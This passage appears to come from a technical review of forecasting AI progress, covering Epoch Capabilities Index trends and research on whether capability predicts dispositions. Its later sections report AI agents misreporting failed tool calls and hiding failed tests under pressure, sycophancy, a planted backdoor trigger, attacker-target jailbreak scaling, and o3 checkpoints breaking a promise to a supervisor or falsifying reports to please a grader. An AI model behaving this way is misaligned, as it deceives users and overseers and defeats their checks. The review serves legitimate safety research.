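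The drawback is that the index uses one number where Ruan and colleagues use three. That number predicts scores moderately well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40, but these benchmarks were also used to fit the index.

A stricter test of the score is whether it predicts something outside the index, such as METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from the capability score to the logarithm of this horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a line based on GPQA results alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. However, the splits were random, so later models appeared in both sets, and the result tests interpolation more than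 forecasting.

### What is arbitrary about the scale

The predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if both are doubled and the slopes halved. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using the WinoGrande benchmark, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes those two models at 130 and 150 instead, so one old unit is about 24 new points. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

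Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 had 144.3 points in an earlier Epoch AI dataset and 147.1 in the September 2026 version. That 2.8-point difference is more than two months of progress at the recent rate, so a forecaster should take all the scores in a fit from one version of the index.

### The line against release date

Epoch AI fits one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A second line covers 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14, as reported above. On the day o1-mini came out, the second line was 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the first line's rate.

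The table extends two lines through older models to 9 June 2026, using the September 2026 scores.

| Line fitted to | Slope per year | Prediction for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier models, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 133 |
| Ten non-reasoning frontier models, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 144 |
| Measured: Claude Fable 5 | | 162.5 |

The first row shows the fit a forecaster could have made just before the change. That fit misses by 29 points, far more than error bars based on the scatter of the older models would have covered.

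Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and scored each by how well it predicted later models, mainly over the next six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the growth rate is uncertain. More importantly, the two-line fit could not have predicted the break, because fitting the second line requires data from some reasoning models.

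The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A single straight line fitted these data best. Epoch AI points out that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a break reliably. It also notes that the other three measures lean towards maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train on them easily.

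Dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning also doesn't fully isolate the effect of written-out reasoning. Within the same few months, developers had models write out their reasoning, let them use more computation when answering, and relied more on reinforcement learning. Progress among non-reasoning models sped up too. Their highest score rose from 130.0 to 137.6 between June 2024 and February 2025, about 11 points a year, after rising only 3.8 points in the previous 15 months. This comparison uses only the end points, and the scores have wide uncertainty intervals, but it suggests that written-out reasoning was not the only cause of the faster progress.

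### The curves from ECI to individual benchmarks

A break in the index's trend over time need not change the curve relating the index to a benchmark score. If reasoning training had raised every skill in the usual proportions, reasoning models would have moved up the old curves faster. Nobody appears to have published a formal test of this, but Epoch AI's earlier dataset allows a rough one because it lists index values and benchmark scores for each model and setting.

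The table compares models with nearly the same ECI, grouped by whether they reasoned at length in that run. OTIS Mock AIME has problems in the style of a school maths competition, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Benchmark and ECI range | Average, without reasoning | Average, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME, 135 to 137 | 33% (5 results) | 50% (4 results) |
| OTIS Mock AIME, 138 to 139 | 44% (4 results) | 59% (4 results) |
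| FrontierMath, 135 to 137 | 4.3% (3 results) | 1.5% (2 results) |
| FrontierMath, 138 to 139 | 5.0% (4 results) | 6.7% (3 results) |

On OTIS Mock AIME, the curve seems to have shifted. In the lower range, every result with reasoning beats every result without it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% and GPT-4.5 scored 38%, while o1-mini scored 47% with reasoning at its high setting. This comparison probably understates the gap somewhat, because a good score on this benchmark also raises a model's ECI. FrontierMath shows no consistent difference, but its scores are so close to zero that one would be hard to detect.

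This evidence is thin because the groups are tiny and several results come from the same model at different settings. Also, o1-preview, just below the range at 134.7, scored only 31%, about the same as non-reasoning models with a similar ECI. Some models also departed far from the curves before reasoning models existed. Falcon 180B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B have almost the same ECI (114.0 and 113.6) but scored 54% and 84% on GSM8K.

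Still, a forecaster who had fitted OTIS Mock AIME scores against ECI on non-reasoning models would have underestimated the first reasoning models by about 16 points, even knowing their exact ECI. This error is limited because a few results from new models are enough to correct a shifted curve, whereas the old line against date falls a further 8 points behind every year.

### Departures from the newer line

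Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial page of notes on Anthropic's documents, this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

On that internal index, Anthropic's frontier had risen by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the trend line, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The factor depends so heavily on the starting point that it mostly reflects one unusual model, Mythos Preview.

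Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview and was only about 1 point above the same line, within the normal scatter around it. Two models released by one developer in the same month can therefore differ by several months of progress. Opus 4.7's score doesn't show that the frontier had slowed again, because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier.

The slope of the public index did not change again over the following months. Claude Fable 5, the last model in Epoch AI's fit, was within a point of the line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, a later model, a score of 166, which the extended line reaches in late September 2026. The prediction was fairly easy to meet, however, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for that time runs from about 163 to 172. A model could have been almost three months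 behind the line or almost five months ahead of it and still been inside the interval.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed those two models at the top of the index in November 2026. The extended line gives 168 for mid-November.

### Whether a point is always the same size

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The benchmark results alone can't establish this. Suppose we define a new scale by

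$$K_m = 2^{(C_m - 130)/5}.$$

Substituting $C_m = 130 + 5\log_2 K_m$ into the original formula rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a $K_m$ of 1 and GPT-5 has 16. The predicted scores and the ranking of models stay exactly the same, but steady growth in $C_m$ becomes exponential growth in $K_m$. The $K_m$ scale is also plausible, because it doubles every 5 ECI points, as METR's time horizon roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index. The equal spacing of ECI points comes from the choice to use the same logistic curve for every benchmark, and another curve could fit the results about as well with different spacing.

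For forecasting, this matters less than it might seem. If the aim is to predict a benchmark score, either scale will do, as long as the forecaster also converts the curve. It matters much more for statements about the speed of progress. On a new scale $K = g(C)$, the rate of progress is

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}.$$

If $g$ is smooth, $g'(C)$ is nearly the same just before and just after a sudden change, so a sharp bend in the trend remains after the conversion. The conversion does not preserve the ratio of 14 to 6, because the two lines mostly cover different capability levels, where $g'(C)$ may differ.

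That defence fails if the scale itself changed when reasoning models arrived, and there is reason to think it might have. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of the newer ones test maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning training improves most. As these benchmarks enter the index, it gives those skills more weight, so models that are good at them score higher even if their other abilities have hardly changed. The same concern applies to the maths index and to METR's mostly software-based tasks, so their agreement with the ECI is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be.

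Refitting the index using only benchmarks that existed before September 2024 would be a sensible check, but it would have limited power because the strongest models now score near 100% on many of them. The acceleration is well established for maths and programming benchmarks but remains uncertain for everything else.

Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises a model's ECI by more than its general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Epoch AI runs many evaluations itself and collects independent leaderboards, so a developer can't raise its score just by choosing which results to publish, but it can still train a model to do well on those same tests.

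### Uneven skills and domain-specific indices

Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation in the errors of their fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images.

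Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A maths score of 160 means that a model does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Lee's figures show how much this can matter:

| Model | General | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given here | 167 |

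A forecaster predicting performance on a new programming test would put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 using the general index, but Fable 5.1 ahead using the software index. The software index is the better independent variable for this prediction, provided the new test is not one of its components.

Domain-specific indices use less data. Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain, and one odd result can greatly change an average of two scores. The maths and software indices also reuse benchmarks from the general index, so they can't measure skills that the general index leaves out. Only the cybersecurity index adds many tests of its own.

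Some of those missing skills probably matter in ordinary work. Hong tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the general index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A record ECI therefore doesn't show that a model can do this kind of work to a professional standard.

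## Deception and other dispositions compared with capability

Researchers have mostly tested whether capability scores predict other abilities. Far fewer have tested whether the scores predict dispositions, and the results so far depend on the disposition, the test conditions, and which developer made the models.

### Safety benchmarks against a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks actually measured capability. If so, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, hence the title. They used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark across 26 chat models. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour here, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved less safely.

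| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
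| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top three rows look like further tests of capability. ETHICS, for example, measures whether a model recognises a moral consideration, and a model can do that without acting on it. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate more closely with capability than tests of propensity do, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

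The paper describes the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low. That suits its purpose, because a developer can't improve these results just by training a stronger model. For a forecaster, however, a correlation of −0.67 is as useful as one of 0.67. Among these 26 models, capability predicted sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark typically predicts another.

The weak correlations for bias are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.64, which is consistent with no relation or a fairly strong one. Pooling model families can also hide opposite trends within individual families. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.70 with capability even among base models, yet in Ruan and colleagues' data they fall with size in the Pythia family.

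How strongly a disposition correlates with capability can also depend on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that calibration on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when measured with the Brier score, but 0.20 when measured directly as the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so across models it mostly tracks accuracy.

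These are correlations among existing models. Ren and colleagues did not fit a curve to weaker models and use it to predict stronger ones.

### How DecepEval measures deception

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and more detailed evidence from a benchmark for AI agents, tested on nine recent models. The benchmark has three families of tasks, set in 28 professional scenarios such as clinical trials and financial compliance.

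In the tool-use tasks, the agent looks something up and reports what it found. Some tools are designed to fail and return an explicit error message, so an agent that then claims to have downloaded a file is misreporting. In the coding tasks, the agent completes, repairs or tests a function taken from a real Python project, then reports on its work. Deception here includes hiding a failed test or claiming to have run one that it never ran. The long-horizon tasks have several stages, and new information arrives partway through. In one, an aviation-safety authorisation becomes invalid after the agent has recorded it, and the agent must then write a final directive for the safety desk.

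Every task comes in a neutral and an induced version, giving 1,532 pairs. The induced version adds pressure (a threatened penalty), an incentive, an opportunity (weak checking of the agent's work) or a conflict between goals. The facts, files and tools stay the same, so any systematic difference in behaviour between the versions comes from the added text.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, judged the results. Its instructions were to call a report deceptive only if the agent had received the relevant fact and then contradicted or concealed it in a way that could mislead the recipient. Honest reports of failure did not count as deceptive. On 100 sampled cases, the judge agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators 97% of the time.

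| Model | Tool use: neutral → induced | Coding: neutral → induced | Long-horizon: neutral → induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% → 78.4% | 7.2% → 43.5% | 50.5% → 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% → 66.6% | 13.2% → 28.0% | 54.7% → 97.1% |
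| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

Deception increased in all 27 comparisons, by 42 percentage points on average.

### Capability and deception in the nine models

Xu and colleagues plotted these rates against each model's score on a capability benchmark for similar tasks, such as SciCode for the coding tasks. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less under inducement, but in coding they tended weakly to deceive more. In the long-horizon tasks, most induced rates were so close to 100% that capability could make little visible difference.

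Part of the tool-use trend could reflect competence rather than honesty. For the tool-use and long-horizon tasks, the judge's instructions treat a calculation mistake as honest only if nothing shows that the agent had received the contrary fact. A weak model that read an error message and then lost track of it might count as deceptive. This can't easily explain the whole trend, because more capable models also showed smaller increases in deception rates from the neutral to the induced versions, which contain the same facts.

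Xu and colleagues also report that related models behave alike. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 are the clearest example. Their capability scores differ, but their deception rates are within about 5 points of each other in every condition. The pattern is much weaker for other models from the same developer, as the average differences in induced rates show:

| Task family | Two models from the same developer | Two models from different developers |
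|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 14 points | 25 points |
| Coding | 21 points | 22 points |
| Long-horizon | 15 points | 18 points |

These averages are rough because there are only five same-developer pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, from an earlier generation, is far from both newer Claude models in tool use and coding. Sharing a recent training recipe may matter more than sharing a developer, although the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

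Models of similar capability from different developers can have very different rates of induced deception. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol have similar scores on the long-horizon capability benchmark, but their induced deception rates are 94.0% and 47.8%. In coding, Claude models deceived more under inducement than GPT models of comparable ability.

### Why one curve cannot fit them

A curve $y = f(x)$ makes one prediction for each value of $x$. If two models have the same capability score but deception rates of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the larger of the two errors is at least

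$$\frac{|y_1 - y_2|}{2}.$$

If we treat the similar scores of GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol as equal, the limit is 23 percentage points. A more flexible curve would not help, because the limit applies to every function of $x$. The forecaster needs a different or additional variable.

One option is to give each developer $d$ its own starting point, as *Sloth* does for skills:

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = a_d + b\,x.$$

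Fitting this formula to nine models from five developers requires six constants: the slope $b$ and an intercept for each developer. Grok and GLM have one model each, so their intercepts fit them perfectly whatever the slope, and they provide no check on the formula. That leaves seven models to estimate the other four constants. The slope would also have to differ between tool use and coding, probably in sign.

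The forecaster also has to decide which conditions to predict for. In the long-horizon tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest deception rate in the neutral version and the highest in the induced one. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between neutral and induced rates is 0.48 in tool use, 0.63 in coding and −0.10 in the long-horizon tasks. Ranking models by their neutral rates in the long-horizon tasks would therefore not help predict which ones deceive most when induced.

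Deception can fall as inducements are added. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of its transcripts included safety warnings, which suggests that the combination made the manipulation obvious. The combination may also have made it obvious that this was a test, so evaluation awareness could have contributed to the fall.

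### The cost of correcting a disposition

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effort needed to correct a disposition instead of the disposition itself. For a risk $r$, the "alignment burden" is the amount of data or compute that a given training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target:

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}.$$

Each risk has its own exponent. If the budget for safety training grows in proportion to $N$, the correction takes up a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1 and a growing share when it is above 1. In the framework, $N$ can be parameter count, training compute or a capability score, but both studies so far have used parameter count.

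For the main study, Canale preregistered the analysis, then trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B with the same corrective method. The targets were at most 55% agreement with the user's stated opinions, at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA, and at most 5% risky answers to questions about topics such as power and survival.

| Risk | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent in compute (adjusted interval) | Verdict |
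|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Gets relatively cheaper |
| Risky stated dispositions | No trend, 37% to 48% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Gets relatively cheaper |

The table separates how common a behaviour is from how hard it is to correct. Sycophancy increased greatly with size in the untrained models, mostly on political questions, but there is no clear sign that it became relatively harder to remove. Risky answers showed no trend with size, but according to the fit, correcting them took about one-thirteenth as many examples at 72B as at 0.5B. The exponent in compute is still positive because each example uses more compute in a larger model.

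Canale also planted a hidden behaviour, making models of up to 14B parameters respond with a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every size, but without that knowledge the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Too few of these latter runs reached the target to estimate an exponent.

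### Which of its predictions held

Earlier in the same paper, Canale reanalyses published data on Pythia text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% on the main task, spotting spam, grew as $N^{0.60}$. When Canale fitted the trend without the largest model, the compute that model needed fell within the fit's 95% interval. The held-out test succeeded, though the classifiers had at most 2.6 billion parameters.

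The equivalent prediction for sycophancy failed at first. The law, fitted without the 72B model, predicted that a model of that size would need far fewer examples than the 2,048 to 4,096 needed in the single planned run. Canale then added two more runs, which needed only 128 to 256 examples, within the predicted interval. The original miss was therefore peculiar to one training run. If the unusual run had been at a smaller size, it would have distorted the fit.

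The assumption of a constant exponent held up less well. For risky dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 for models of 3B and above, and at 72B the estimated local slope was close to 1. Canale proves that this happens whenever a burden is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose, for example, that two kinds of failure together cost

$$B(N) = 10N^{0.3} + N^{1.2},$$

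with $N$ in billions. The burden is 11 at 1B and 36 at 10B. A power law through those two points predicts 117 at 100B, but the true value is 291, because the faster-growing term has taken over. Fits to small models therefore underestimate the burden for large ones, as long as the burden really is a sum of this kind.

Some results also depend on how Canale defined the target. Large Qwen2.5 models start close to the 10% limit for false answers, so they have less to correct. When the target was changed to halving each model's initial error, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. Both favourable verdicts held in a preregistered replication on Qwen3 models of up to 14B. For risky dispositions, however, leaving out the smallest model raised the exponent from 0.30 to 0.85, and the interval then included 1.

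All the main measurements used questions with two possible answers. A model that has learned to pick the safe option may still behave badly as an agent, which is what DecepEval tests.

### Measuring the propensity directly

If capability doesn't determine a disposition, a forecaster can measure the disposition and use both. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do this by placing each model at a point $\theta$ on a scale for one propensity, running from about −3 to +3. Each question gets an "ideal band" on the same scale, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, within which a model is likely to answer well:

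$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

These are the rising and falling curves described earlier. The constant $A$ makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. Without it, a question with a narrow band would look difficult even for a model with exactly the right disposition. The steepness $a$ is also larger for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at the edges.

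A question about risk might have a band from −3 (reckless) to 1 (slightly too cautious). If its basic steepness is 1 before the adjustment for width, the probability of success is 100% at $\theta = -1$, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears, leaving the standard formula for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate $\theta$ by finding the value that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. When they used prompts to push models towards either extreme, propensities measured on one benchmark predicted those models' behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone.

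That is good evidence that propensities carry information that capability scores lack. The four propensities tested were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Deception was not tested. The later battery by Romero and colleagues includes rubrics and questions for many more traits.

The held-out test covered new tasks but not stronger models. A researcher can measure an existing model's $\theta$ with easy questions and then predict the model's behaviour on harder or more expensive tasks. For an unbuilt model, the researcher must also forecast $\theta$, and the framework gives no rule for how it changes with scale.

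### A general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, looked for a single number that summarises many dispositions, much as a capability score summarises many abilities. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. In most scenarios, behaving well has some drawback. In one, a user claiming expertise pushes the model to withdraw a correct criticism of a business plan. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios.

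Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second only 7.8%. Self-preservation was an exception. Its loading on the first component was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from 0 with 24 models, so that component is almost no help in forecasting self-preservation.

For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation between the general factor and capability was 0.72. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the variance in alignment. In terms of prediction error, the gain is smaller than that sounds:

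$$\sqrt{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 0.69,$$

so a forecaster who knows a model's index still has 69% of the typical error of one who guesses the average for every model. The correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.89.

Alignment also tracks capability only loosely when individual models are compared. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.00 on alignment, below the older Claude 4 Sonnet at 4.33, although it clearly did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Size didn't have a consistent effect within model families. Among four Qwen3 models, the average alignment score rose from 3.31 at 14B to 3.77 at 235B. But Mistral Large 3 scored 2.92, below Mistral's small and medium models and the lowest of all.

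The general factor may come from how developers work more than from capability. A company that invests heavily in making its models honest probably also trains them to resist manipulation and accept correction, so these behaviours would rise together. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, a gap they attribute partly to greater spending on alignment at the major labs. If an equally capable developer spent less on alignment, the earlier relation with capability would overestimate how well its models behave.

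Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict how it behaves in untested situations, but they did not test this on held-out stronger models. DecepEval's results for newer models give some reason to doubt it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest general scores of Petrova and Burden's 24 models. Their successors, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, had the highest average deception rates of DecepEval's nine models in the neutral versions, at about 29%. This shows that a developer's good results on one set of alignment tests may not carry over to its next models on another, but it doesn't refute the general factor, because the two benchmarks share no models and define good behaviour differently.

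### A difference in capability as the variable

For some behaviours, the relevant variable is the gap in capability between two models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of language models in which an attacker tried to get a target to break its safety rules. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used this gap to predict how often attacks on a given target would succeed.

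The simplest curve of this kind is

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha + \beta\,(S_{\text{attacker}} - S_{\text{target}}),$$

where $y$ is the success rate and $S$ is a capability score. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1 (invented values). An attacker with a score of 150 then succeeds 73% of the time against a target at 140, and 27% against one at 160. A developer who tests successive models with the same attacker will see their resistance improve. If attackers improve just as fast, the success rate in actual use stays at 73%.

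A trend fitted against the target's capability alone therefore holds only for the attacker in the test. Canale raises the same problem for alignment burden. A fixed attacker or judge may miss a growing proportion of failures as the models get stronger, which would make the exponent look too low. The proposed check is to repeat the measurement with an evaluator that grows with the model.

Using a difference also makes the spacing of the capability scale matter more. Stretching the scale is harmless for a forecast from a single score, as in the ECI example, but a fit against a gap assumes that a 10-point gap means the same from 130 to 140 as from 150 to 160. The forecaster also has to predict two scores instead of one, and the attacker may come from another developer.

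## Behaviour that changes during reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers have a model attempt many tasks, such as programming problems, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This training produced the reasoning models, whose benchmark scores rose faster than those of earlier models, and it can also change a model's dispositions.

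Behaviour that changes during reinforcement learning is a hard test for the variables in the earlier sections. All the checkpoints from one run have the same parameter count and, because they share a base model, the same pretraining loss. If behaviour changes during the run, a plot against either variable shows several rates at the same x-value. Total training compute grows, but if reinforcement learning adds 10% to it, the last checkpoint is only 0.04 further along a log₁₀ scale than the base model. A capability score can change much more during the same run.

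### Reward-seeking during one run of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of a disposition during such a run. It studies reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

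They took four checkpoints, from early to late, of an OpenAI o3 run that trained for capability and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they did the following:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users might prefer ordinary loops.
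2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents. The documents described only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention the preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

If $R_1$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and $R_2$ is the rate when users prefer them, the measure is

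$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learned only that the grader rewards comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in preliminary experiments. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may not believe them or may recognise that it is being tested.

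The experiment covered three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Combining the three styles with six pairs of parties and two directions for each preference gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps within pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on two of the four main evaluations it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

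Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then do a coding task that required the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
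| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In the first column, two models with the same parameter count and base model differ by 47 points. By the limit given in the previous section, any curve fitted against either variable must miss one of them by at least 23.5 points.

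Højmark and colleagues partly validated the measure by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one known party. The measure identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

These results show the direction of the change but don't give a curve to forecast from. They come from four checkpoints of one run, and nobody used the earlier checkpoints to predict a later one. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models, which may notice that someone has implanted a belief.

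### Whether capability would have tracked the change

A capability score would probably have ranked the four checkpoints correctly, because capability also rises during such a run. So would anything else that rises throughout, including the number of training steps. Suppose that the gap depends on both the capability score $S$ and the amount of reinforcement learning $R$:

$$\Delta = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma R.$$

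If the score rises steadily during the run, so that $S = a + bR$, this becomes

$$\Delta = (\alpha + \beta a) + (\beta b + \gamma)R.$$

The data determine only the sum $\beta b + \gamma$, so a gap caused entirely by capability would look the same as one caused entirely by reinforcement learning.

Capability could also distort the measurement. A later checkpoint might learn the documents better, or recall them more often because it reasons for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change. The pairs without the grader are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model with no preference between pleasing users and pleasing OpenAI's leadership will show no gap between the two, however well it learns the documents.

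Separating the two variables requires models with equal capability scores but different amounts of reinforcement learning. A researcher could start from one checkpoint, train one copy with reinforcement learning, and train another on human-written worked solutions until their benchmark results match. Solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning would be less suitable, since they might pass on that model's behaviour. If the two copies had the same gap, capability would be the better independent variable, because it would cover both kinds of training. If the copy trained with reinforcement learning had a larger gap, forecasters using capability would also need to know how a model became capable.

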